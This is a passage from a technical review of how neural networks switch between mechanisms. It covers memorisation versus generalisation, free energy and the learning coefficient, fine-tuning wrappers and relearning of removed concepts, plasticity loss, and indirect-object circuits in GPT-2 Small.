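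The length of a compressed program is also a crude measure of what is simple for a transformer. In three of the classification experiments, networks trained on few items memorised them sooner than the formula predicted, because the programs for memorising and copying were about equally long. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the length of the copying program by five, which improved the fit. But they chose this correction after seeing the problem, so these three experiments are weak evidence that the formula can predict results in advance.

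Another limit is that Wurgaft and colleagues compared the formula with networks only on sequences from the training tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) give a reason to expect different behaviour on new tasks in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, which is almost the same problem as the urns. For familiar dice, the network's internal state was close to a weighted mixture of stored task vectors. For unfamiliar dice, networks that had trained on enough different dice could instead use statistics of the sequence, which they represented in directions almost at right angles to the task vectors. Such a network can retrieve on one input and generalise on another, so a single share fitted to familiar inputs may not describe how it handles new ones.

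The formula can't explain grokking either. In modular addition, both mechanisms fit the training sums, so the loss gap is close to zero, and with enough sums the memorising mechanism also has the longer description. The formula therefore predicts that the network will generalise from the beginning. Real networks memorise first because the generalising circuit is slower to learn, and the formula doesn't include learning speed.

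### Free energy and the meaning of λ

Researchers can also measure complexity in the weights themselves. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics based on work by Sumio Watanabe, describes how much Bayesian probability lies near a given solution. After $n$ observations, a setting of the weights counts in proportion to $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is its loss. Settings near the solution therefore contribute much probability only if their loss is within about $1/n$ of the solution's. The total probability near a solution depends on its loss and on the volume of nearby settings that meet this condition.

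The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast that volume shrinks as the standard gets stricter. If we allow an extra loss of $\varepsilon$, the volume is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. For example, if a single weight $w$ has a best value of zero and moving it adds a loss of $w^2$, then allowing an extra loss of 0.0001 lets $w$ range from −0.01 to 0.01. The width of this range grows as the square root of $\varepsilon$, so λ is 1/2. If the added loss is $w^4$ instead, the range is ten times as wide and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ, so λ is in this sense a measure of how many weights need precise values.

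With $\varepsilon = 1/n$, the probability near the solution is proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. The *free energy* is the negative logarithm of this,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

and the solution with the lower free energy is more probable. If memorising has the lower loss but the higher λ, it takes over once

$$\frac{n}{\log n} > \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

With a loss gap of 0.1 and a λ gap of 10, the switch comes after about 650 observations. Doubling the λ gap raises the figure to about 1,460, a little more than twice as many, whereas doubling the complexity gap in the earlier example quadrupled the switching time. Under both formulas, simple solutions come first and accurate ones later, but the predicted switching times differ. The free-energy formula describes an ideal reasoner that makes full use of every observation, and it has no term for the slowing progress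 of a real network.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to two-layer transformers trained on linear regression. Each network was trained on between 1 and 32,768 tasks, except for one that received an endless supply of new tasks. Networks with up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising mechanism, those with 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those with 182 or 256 ended in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. Networks with very few tasks went straight to memorising.

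Free energy offers an explanation for all three patterns. With few tasks, the memorising solution should have a lower loss and a lower λ than ridge regression, so ridge regression never has an advantage. With more tasks, the λ of the memorising solution should rise above that of ridge regression, which then has the lower free energy for a while. With very many tasks, the two solutions differ so little in loss that memorising would take over only after very long training.

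To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by randomly nudging the weights of finished networks and measuring how much the loss rose. For the memorising networks, λ grew with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience began. The estimate doesn't use the timing of the switch, so this agreement supports the theory. But λ stopped growing above 32 tasks, which the theory did not predict. They suspect that the networks had not fully learned to memorise. They also describe the match with Bayesian inference as qualitative, because nobody has derived the same rule for gradient descent. Their account predicts the order in which the mechanisms appear, but not the training step at which the network switches.

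### Accounts based on learning speed

Gibson and colleagues found that the mechanism that forms first depends on a race between circuits. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) had worked out such a race in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, using an even simpler network with one attention layer and an MLP. The network received 100 labelled items, then one of them again without its label. It could supply the missing label by copying it from the sequence or by memorising the labels of all the training items. Networks memorised when there were far fewer than about 10,000 training items and learned to copy when there were far more.

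One explanation would be that the MLP has no room for more than 10,000 labels. Nguyen and Reddy argue instead that memorising more items takes longer, which gives copying time to form. They built a simplified model in which the MLP and the attention layer each produce a score for the label, and the network adds the two scores. Two numbers describe the attention layer. One is $\beta$, which sets how strongly it attends to the matching item, and the other is $w$, which sets how strongly the copied label affects the answer. Early in training, they change at the rates

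$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c}{\ell}\left(e^{\beta} - k w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c}{\ell}\,w\,e^{\beta},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of items in the sequence. The factor $c$ is the average probability that the MLP alone still gives to the wrong label, and $k$ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on the MLP.

At the start, the MLP predicts at chance and $c$ is 0.5. If memorising has lowered $c$ to 0.005, copying develops 100 times more slowly, which is gradient starvation again. A network that memorises its items almost perfectly before copying forms will never learn to copy. If it can't memorise them perfectly, $c$ stays above zero and copying eventually appears.

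Until copying appears, memorising affects copying, but the MLP memorises as fast as it would without an attention layer. Researchers can therefore measure separately how the speed of memorising depends on the number of items, then compare it with the time copying takes to form. Nguyen and Reddy report that the threshold follows from these speeds. They also found that the time copying takes to form is exponentially sensitive to the starting weights. Near the threshold, two networks with the same data and settings can end up with different mechanisms, so a formula that contains only the data and the number of steps can't predict which mechanism a particular network will use.

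Nguyen and Reddy's networks could later lose the ability to copy, but for a different reason from the one in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. Since the last item was an exact copy, copying could already answer nearly every training sequence, and memorising had almost no advantage in loss. With a loss gap this small, the formula would predict an almost endless delay before the switch. But copying faded when weight decay was stronger in the attention layer than in the MLP, so calculating the timing in this task would require knowing the strength of weight decay in each part of the network.

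Researchers can also make predictions by studying the learning process, without fitting a curve to the switch. From the equations for their simplified transformer, Gibson and colleagues calculated how the time an induction head takes to form should depend on the length $\ell$ of the training sequences. The weak regularities that start the process are averaged over the whole sequence, so longer sequences dilute them. For networks that predict only the last state, the time should grow as $\ell/\log \ell$, so it should be a little over three times as long for sequences of 1,024 states as for 256. The prediction held in the simplified transformer and in a more standard one without its first MLP. It did not extend to more elaborate optimisers and ways of encoding position. It also gives only ratios, so researchers must measure one formation time before they can calculate the others.

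### More tasks or less data per task?

Increasing the number of tasks usually also reduces the data for each one. In Wurgaft and colleagues' main experiment with urns, a network was trained on 6.4 million sequences, which is 400,000 per urn with 16 urns but about 1,600 per urn with 4,096. A change of mechanism that seems to depend on the number of tasks could therefore depend on the amount of training data for each task.

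The amount of data per task can't be the whole explanation for late switches to memorising. If a network needed a fixed number of sequences to memorise each urn, doubling the number of urns would double the switching time. The measured switching times grew faster than that, so each urn needed more data when there were more urns. Data per task is a more plausible cause in the race early in training. Nguyen and Reddy's network is trained on each item less often when there are more items, which is one reason memorising would take longer.

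Researchers could separate the two by adding tasks and training for longer, so that the network sees as many sequences from each task as before. They could also keep the number of tasks fixed and give the network fewer distinct sequences from each. In the second test, however, a network that sees the same few sequences repeatedly might memorise them instead of the tasks.

### Does generalisation last for ever?

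In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression and found a threshold in the number of tasks. The networks memorised below the threshold and behaved like ridge regression above it. Raventós's team also claimed, according to Wurgaft and colleagues, that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression, no matter how long training continues.

Wurgaft and colleagues call this claim false. Their own networks, trained on 256 or 512 regression tasks, moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising mechanism during training, but they approached the memorising one faster, so in relative terms they drifted towards it. Wurgaft and colleagues think such networks would probably switch eventually, though perhaps only after very long training.

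This evidence shows that the networks drift, but not that they will ever switch. With many tasks, the two mechanisms make similar predictions, so a network can get closer to both just by becoming more accurate. The networks also tended to level off before they had fully memorised. Under the formula, generalisation could also last for any practical length of time, because the switching time becomes extremely long as the loss gap approaches zero.

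In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, networks above the threshold stayed close to ridge regression until training ended. Free energy predicts that they should eventually leave it, since memorising has a slightly lower loss for any finite number of tasks. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why the networks stayed, but suggest that they may lack the capacity to memorise so many tasks, need more training, or have become less able to learn. Gradient descent may also differ from Bayesian inference here.

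Gibson and colleagues favour limited capacity as the explanation. They estimate the limit at about 7,000 Markov chains, using a curve for the delay before memorising that is mainly proportional to $(7000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains. On this part of the curve, the delay is about 12 times as long for 6,000 chains as for 3,500, and more than 1,000 times as long for 6,900. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no such limit. The two predictions differ most near 7,000 chains, where the training runs needed to compare them would be extremely long. Over the range that is practical to test, it may be hard to tell whether the delay becomes infinite at a limit or only rises steeply.

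The formula and the limit may be compatible. Wurgaft and colleagues calculate the loss gap from an ideal mechanism that stores every task exactly, but a real network may have room for only some of the tasks, or for approximate versions of them. If the best memorising mechanism it can hold predicts no better than the generalising one, the loss gap is zero or negative, and switching to memorisation would not lower the loss. Capacity would then determine whether a switch is possible, and the formula would apply only where it is.

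### How to tell a race from a preference

A good fit to training runs doesn't show whether a network uses a mechanism because it was quicker to learn or because training favours it in the long run. Memorising more tasks takes longer and needs a longer description, so both accounts predict that more tasks favour generalising at a given training step. They differ on whether a network's history affects which mechanism it ends up using.

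One test would be to take two networks of the same design, one that generalises and one that has memorised the training tasks, and train both on those same tasks. Researchers might prepare the second network by adding the tasks a few at a time, so that it can memorise each group before the next arrives. If training favours one mechanism in the long run, both networks should end up with it. If the outcome depends only on which mechanism develops first, each network should keep the one it started with.

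The researchers would also repeat the test with slower learning in one circuit, as Gibson and colleagues did for the attention that pair inference needs. Slower learning should only delay the result if one circuit is favored in the long run, but it can change which circuit wins if the two are in a race.

Existing results suggest that both accounts are partly right. When Gibson and colleagues slowed one circuit, the threshold moved, as the race account predicts. Ungrokking in Varma and colleagues' networks looks more like a preference, because those networks stopped using a mechanism they had already learned. But the results also depended on the starting weights, so history mattered too.

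The main difficulty is that two networks that still use different mechanisms after 100,000 steps might end up with the same one after 10 million, so researchers would need to check whether the difference between them is shrinking. The easiest starting point would be a moderate number of tasks, for which the formula predicts a switch well before the end of training.

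## What happens to the old mechanism when the data change and training continues?

The networks trained on Markov chains, urns and regression tasks switched mechanisms while the kind of data stayed the same. People often change the data on purpose, for example to make a network drop a shortcut. The network's answers may then improve, but the improvement doesn't show whether the old mechanism is gone.

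### An easier rule appears partway through

In *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to 99 people and 99 very small networks. In each trial, a person saw a cloud of moving dots, pressed one of two keys and found out whether the choice was right. The direction of the dots' motion determined the correct key. In the hardest trials, only 5% of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. The dots were all orange or all purple, and for the first 400 trials their colour was unrelated to the correct key. After that, one key was always correct for orange and the other for purple, but nobody told the participants.

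The direction rule still worked as well as before, but it had never worked well in the hard trials. With 5% or 10% of the dots moving together, people had chosen correctly only 60% or 63% of the time, so the colour rule could still improve their results.

Löwe's team fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy in the hardest trials. They counted a person as having switched if the curve rose more steeply than any curve from a control group for whom colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people switched, on average 130 trials after the change. Their accuracy in the hardest trials rose from 62% in the 50 trials before the switch to 83% in the 50 trials after it.

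The networks had one input for motion, $x_m$, and one for colour, $x_c$. They multiplied each by a weight $w$ and a gate $g$:

$$\hat{y} = \text{sign}(g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + \eta),$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and the sign of the result selects the key. Training added noise to every update and applied an *L1 penalty* to the gates, which pulls a gate towards zero equally hard however small it already is. (The pull of ordinary weight decay gets weaker as a weight shrinks.) Of the 99 networks, 46 switched, after an average of 175 trials.

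The update rule helps explain why only some of them did. Suppose the correct answer is +1 and both the colour input and the colour weight are positive. Apart from noise, the colour gate then changes in proportion to

$$x_c\, w_c\, e - \lambda,$$

where $e$ is the gap between the correct answer and the network's output before taking the sign, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In these networks, $x_c$ was about 0.22 and $\lambda$ was 0.07. When colour became useful, the colour weight had an average size of 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others. With a weight of 1.2, the gate opens whenever the error is above 0.27. With a weight of 0.4, it opens only when the error is above 0.80, which mostly means the hardest trials, and it closes again in the easier ones. Even at an error of 1, the gate with the larger weight opens about eleven times as fast. As it opens,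 the colour weight also starts to receive a learning signal, so the two speed each other up.

The difference in colour weights came from noise in the updates. While colour was random, the penalty kept the colour gate near zero, so the weight behind it had almost no effect on the output. The penalty didn't apply to the weight itself, so noise could make it large. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge", although colour carried no information at that stage. Giving new networks weights of the size found in the switching networks raised the share that switched from 46.5% to 70.7%. Without noise in the updates, none switched.

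A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later. Networks with an ordinary squared penalty, or with none, started using colour sooner and scored better overall. Weight decay helps to bring about grokking by weakening the old mechanism, but here regularisation delayed the switch by holding back an input that had not yet been useful.

By the end of training, the average motion gate was 0.2 in the networks that had switched and 0.5 in the others. The old rule had lost influence even though it had never failed. This is probably due to gradient starvation. Once colour gives the right output, little error remains to counteract the penalty that pushes the motion gate closed. The share of networks that switch also depends on their design. With a hidden layer of 48 units, only 18.2% switched abruptly.

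### Reweighting features that are already there

Larger networks may also contain a useful feature before they rely on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. An ordinary image network was right 98.1% of the time on average, but only 74.9% for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

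They then replaced only the network's last layer, which computes the answer as a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. They trained the new layer on a small set of pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations and kept the rest of the network fixed. Accuracy for the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while the average fell to 94.2%. For hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the same method raised accuracy in the worst group from 46.9% to 88.3% and lowered the average from 95.3% to 91.3%. A new last layer can't create features, so the earlier layers must already have computed the information about the bird or the hair that it used.

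A network trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird scored 38.4% in the worst group when some backgrounds did not match. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, the same network scored 94% without retraining. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start scored 95.5%.

These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have already learned a lot about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without pretraining, on pictures like Shah and colleagues', which joined a handwritten digit to a harder image. When the digit predicted every label, the networks again relied on it alone and scored 0% in the worst group. But a linear classifier trained on their internal features could still identify the harder image with high accuracy when that image showed another digit or clothing. When it showed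 a car or truck, the classifier could do so only if the digit had been wrong in at least a small share of the training pictures (they tried 1% and 5%).

If the data change, gradient descent may only need to give more weight to a feature the network has already learned but doesn't use, which should take far less training than learning that feature from scratch.

However, reweighting has limits. On pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining only its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%, so most of the shift towards shape required changes in earlier layers.

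### Removing the shortcut from the data

Fine-tuning that leaves a shortcut in place can still make a network look as if it has switched. In one of Lubana and colleagues' experiments with pasted boxes, there were ten classes, and 60% of the training photographs had a box in the position for their class. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 photographs without boxes. On new photographs without boxes, it scored 75.7%, so it had clearly learned something about the objects. But when they put the boxes back, the score depended on where the boxes were:

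| Test photographs | Ordinary fine-tuning | Last layer only | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 95.1% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 36.3% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, wrong photograph | 83.4% | 57.1% | 8.75% |

A network that ignored the box would score about the same in the first three tests and about 10% in the last, where only the box indicates the class. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still relied more on the box than on the object whenever the two indicated different classes.

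Retraining only the last layer also failed here, although it had worked for water birds, perhaps because the new data differed. In Kirichenko and colleagues' balanced pictures, the background was wrong as often as it was right, so relying on it caused errors, whereas relying on the box caused none in Lubana and colleagues' new photographs because they had no box. In the toy model with a margin of $3c + s$, a grey picture has no colour signal, so its margin is $s$. The gradient for the colour weight $c$ is then zero, and only weight decay, if used, would change $c$. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. If it is right, data meant to remove a shortcut should include examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

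### Paths between two mechanisms

Lubana's group also studied how far apart two mechanisms are in the space of possible weights. One can picture this space as a landscape in which every point is a setting of all the weights and the height is the loss. Two trained networks are two low points. Earlier research had found that simple paths often join such points without passing over high ground, a property called *mode connectivity*. The simplest path is the straight line

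$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two networks. Halfway along, every weight is the average of its two values.

Lubana and colleagues looked for paths between a network that used the box and one that used the object. They easily found curved paths along which the loss on photographs with boxes stayed low. Straight paths crossed a barrier of high loss, even after the researchers reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. (The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so identical networks can look different.) They conjecture that if no straight path of low loss joins two networks that fit the same data, the networks must use different mechanisms. They showed that this holds for a simplified network with one hidden layer and observed it in experiments with larger image networks.

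The reverse need not be true, as the toy model shows. A pure colour rule with $c = 5/3$ and $s = 0$ and a pure shape rule with $c = 0$ and $s = 5$ both have a margin of 5 on every training picture. Halfway between them, the margin is $2.5 + 2.5 = 5$. The loss is therefore constant along the whole line between them, although the two ends use different mechanisms. Lubana's group note such exceptions and suggest that they require rules of similar complexity.

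With a small or medium learning rate, fine-tuning usually ended at a point connected to the starting point by a straight path of low loss, and the network still responded to the box as before. A large learning rate moved the network across a loss barrier and changed its mechanism, but large rates can also damage useful features, so fine-tuning needs about as much data as training from scratch. Fine-tuning also changed the mechanism when the box had predicted every label in the original data. In that case, the network had learned nothing reusable about the objects.

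*Connectivity-based fine-tuning* builds on this result. It adds two terms to the loss. One raises a barrier between the new weights and the old ones, and the other makes the average features for each class similar with and without the box. In the example above, the method removed nearly all reliance on the box. It was less successful with 100 classes. When 90% of the original photographs had contained a cue, the network still scored 72.9% with a correct cue and only 28.5% with none. The method also requires data both with and without the shortcut, so someone has to identify the shortcut first.

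### Covering the old mechanism with a wrapper

Sometimes the new mechanism is the old one with a small addition. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count particular letters in artificial strings. They took a network trained mostly to count *a*s and fine-tuned it to count *b*s. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so the network could keep counting *a*s and add one.

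They call the added step a *wrapper*. If $f$ is the old mechanism and $g$ is the wrapper, the network now computes $g(f(x))$. When they fine-tuned with a low learning rate, disabling only 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's accuracy at counting *a*s and lowered its accuracy at counting *b*s. A linear decoder could still read the number of *a*s from the network's internal activity.

When the fine-tuned networks were trained on the original task again, a network that had little training in counting *b*s before fine-tuning, and so was the most likely to have learned a wrapper, needed about 3,000 steps to count *a*s perfectly. A comparison network that had only learned to count *b*s needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate. This advantage is fairly small, so the pruning result is better evidence for a wrapper. Networks that had been trained to count both letters recovered within 100 to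 1,000 steps. They seem to have kept two separate ways of counting and changed which one they used.

Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that write simple children's stories. They first trained models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. After one kind of fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories still had a twist, the same share as for a model that had never trained on stories with twists. They then trained both models to write twists:

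| Training steps | Twists suppressed by fine-tuning | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at the start, but the one that had once written twists relearned faster. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on very few stories. The loss is firmer evidence, and in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

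A covered mechanism may not last. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings generated with some of the grammar's rules deleted. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed behaviour that depended on the deleted rules, but the internal information behind that behaviour deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. The paper suggests that early fine-tuning changes the output while leaving the features mostly intact, and that noise in later updates slowly alters features the new data no longer require. The noise seems to wear these features away, unlike in Löwe and colleagues' networks, where it built up an unused weight. A test early in fine-tuning could therefore find an old mechanism that would no longer be detectable after much longer fine-tuning.

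### Relearning after removal

Researchers can also remove parts of a network directly, instead of relying on new data to suppress a mechanism. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this to DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights. They first fine-tuned it to mark names of people, places and organisations in text. Then they ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, disabled the top half, and retrained the model on the same task. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds.

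The score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, returned to 0.915 after two passes through the training data, and reached 0.928 after eight. Before the removal, layer 6, the last layer, had the highest share of the neurons that responded most strongly to place names. Afterwards, its share fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%.

The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before the removal. One had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". This suggests that the network rebuilt the function from neurons that already did something similar, although Lo and colleagues say the relationship is not clear enough for a firm conclusion.

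The quick recovery is less surprising given that relearning most of the task took two passes through the data and the original fine-tuning took only three. Disabling half of all the neurons also damages far more than one concept. In DistilGPT2, a different small model, removing the neurons for place names lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The top-ranked neurons were therefore not the ones that mattered most in that model. The experiment shows that a network can rebuild a lost function when the training data still require it, but it does not show that the function had survived.

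*DETER* (2026) compares two ways of keeping medical knowledge out of language models with up to about a billion weights. One filters medical text out of the training data, and the other suppresses what the model learns about medicine during training. The paper then measures how much medical text each model needs in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an ordinary model does. At the largest size, the suppressed model needed 20.36 times as much medical text as the filtered one.

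The model that had never seen medical text learned it far faster than the model trained to suppress medical knowledge, which complicates the use of relearning speed as a test. Fast relearning is evidence that an old mechanism has survived, but slow relearning doesn't prove that it is gone, because suppression may leave something behind that hinders learning. The result also shows that suppressed abilities don't always return as easily as the twists in children's stories did. This may be partly because *DETER* suppresses the knowledge during pretraining rather than in a short period of fine-tuning afterwards.

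### Telling the outcomes apart

An old mechanism can remain but have less influence, remain beneath a wrapper that changes its effect on the output, or break up so that the network would have to rebuild it. Accuracy on the new data can be the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need to check whether the old behaviour returns after a small intervention, such as retraining the last layer or disabling a few neurons. They also need to ablate the old circuit and see whether the new behaviour survives.

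| What happened to the old mechanism | Old behaviour after a small intervention | New behaviour without the old circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | returns | survives |
| Covered over | returns | fails |
| Needs rebuilding | does not return | depends on whether the new mechanism reuses its parts |

For example, if a network counts *b*s by counting *a*s and adding one, destroying its ability to count *a*s should also destroy its ability to count *b*s. If it has two separate ways of counting and now uses the second, it should still count *b*s correctly after that damage. None of the experiments here included both tests on the same network, so the table is a proposal.

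Each test needs a control in which researchers apply the same intervention to a similar network that never learned the old mechanism, because a new last layer learns something itself and a linear decoder can recover colour even from an untrained network. Ablation can also mislead when rival mechanisms share a circuit, like in-context learning and its competitor in Singh and colleagues' networks. Removing the shared layer would disable both mechanisms, whichever one the network was using, so researchers would have to ablate only the parts that the old mechanism alone uses.

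Some switches may leave a mixture of the old and new mechanisms. In Löwe and colleagues' networks, the motion gate shrank but did not close, which looks like reweighting. If training had continued until the gate reached zero, the motion weight would still have been there, but it would have received no learning signal and been exposed to the same noise that had changed the colour weight. The network could then have gradually lost the mechanism it had at first only downweighted. In ungrokking, too, we can't tell from the drop in accuracy whether the circles are gone or a memorised table now outweighs them.

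### When a network fails to switch

A network may also have difficulty learning any new mechanism if it has lost some of its *plasticity*, the ability to learn from new data. Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuned networks had a different problem, since they kept a shortcut but learned the new photographs well enough. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long series of tasks in image classification and reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. With standard methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning, until they learned no better than a shallow network.

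Larger models seem to lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, later than smaller ones, but they still lose it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens, on a sequence of languages. It tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese, which was not in the training data. Models of every size eventually got worse at this. The decline began later in larger models, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before the decline. The models also lost plasticity when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout, so long training can cause the loss even without a change in the data. These models are much smaller than current commercial ones, so any conclusion about models of that size is an extrapolation.

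Early training may also limit what a network learns later. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017) found that a temporary defect in the training input could permanently impair a network, depending on when the defect began and how long it lasted. The strong connections that formed in the first few passes through the data did not appear to change afterwards. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same sensitivity in simpler networks, whose layers only add and scale their inputs. These networks had separate pathways that competed, and a defect in one did the most harm early in training. The effect was stronger in deeper networks.

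*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that the early connections are less permanent than this implies. Researchers often lower the learning rate during training, so by the time the defect ends, each update may be too small to undo its effects. Raising the learning rate again after the defective period almost closed the gap to networks trained on good data from the start. Part of what looked like a fixed mechanism was therefore a result of the training schedule. Lubana and colleagues also found that a larger learning rate could change a mechanism that a smaller one left in place.

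Resetting a network to random weights would restore plasticity but also discard everything the network has learned. *FIRE* (2026) tested a full reset on language models that continued pretraining on new data. Models that had trained longer beforehand did worse on the new data, as expected from a loss of plasticity. Even so, resetting all the weights gave no better results than continuing with the old ones.

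## Does a trained language model use different mechanisms on different inputs?

A trained language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so any switch between mechanisms has to come from the input. Park and colleagues found such switches in small transformers when they changed the sequence length. Models trained on ordinary text also process different inputs differently. In most known cases, different information passes through largely the same attention heads, and clear cases of separate circuits for one task are rarer.

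### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights, finds the right name, and described a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) summarises the procedure in three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains.

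The model completes the sentence using several kinds of attention head. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads, which also appeared in the Markov chain networks, do much the same, but rely on another head that copies information from the first "John" to the next word. At the end of the prompt, inhibition heads use this information to make the name mover heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

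Researchers usually measure success by the logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong names. It averaged 3.48 for the full model, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John". To see how much the circuit explains, researchers ablate everything outside it by replacing each signal with its average over many prompts. With only the circuit left intact, the logit difference was still 3.12.

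### Repeating both names

Nainani and colleagues then inserted "Mary was happy" after the trip to the store, so that "John gave a drink to" became a separate sentence. Now both names occur twice, so removing repeated names leaves nothing to output. Another version also adds "Mary sat on a bench". If the circuit suppressed the most frequent name, it would now answer "John". The logit differences were:

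| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the two new versions, the full model was less confident but still rated "Mary" more likely, by about 8 to 1 on one and 3.4 to 1 on the other. The original circuit did well on both and outperformed the model it was supposed to explain.

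Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation and called it *S2 Hacking* (S2 is the second occurrence of the subject). In the original sentences only "John" occurs twice, so Wang's team had found important connections into the duplicate detectors only from the second "John". Testing the circuit means ablating all the other connections, including those from the second "Mary". Because this ablation leaves the detectors with information only about the repetition of "John", the inhibition heads suppress "John" and the name movers output "Mary", the correct answer.

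In the full model, the second "Mary" also reaches the detectors. Duplicate token head 3.0 (head 0 of layer 3, counting from zero) and inhibition head 8.6 both respond about equally to the two names. In the isolated circuit, head 8.6 attends to the second "John" more than twice as much as to the second "Mary".

To find out how the full model handles the new sentences, the researchers searched it again for the heads and connections that matter in them. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections. The only additions were ten connections from the second "Mary" and, in the longest version, ten more from the third.

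GPT-2 Small therefore doesn't switch to another circuit when both names occur twice. The three-step description was too simple, because the inhibition heads can receive signals to suppress either name, and the answer depends on the balance between those signals. Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still answers "Mary". The model also does better when "Mary" comes before "John". An early head, 2.2, attends mostly to whichever name came first, but Nainani and colleagues don't determine exactly how the model chooses.

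### The same heads with different signals

A model can use the same attention heads on two inputs but pass different information between those heads. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. When a head attended to a word, they split the head's input into contributions from earlier parts of the model, each along a particular direction in the residual stream. They then removed the most influential contributions one at a time until the head no longer attended to that word. They call the removed contributions *signals*.

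The researchers then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names, and the rest of the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits clustered by wording instead.

In GPT-2 Small, name mover head 9.9 responds to different features depending on the order of the names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer, "Mary", is the second name of a pair. In such sentences, four heads mark the right name with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last word, and the match makes head 9.9 attend to the right name. If "Mary" comes first, this feature no longer picks out the right name, and head 9.9 responds to more general signs of parallel structure.

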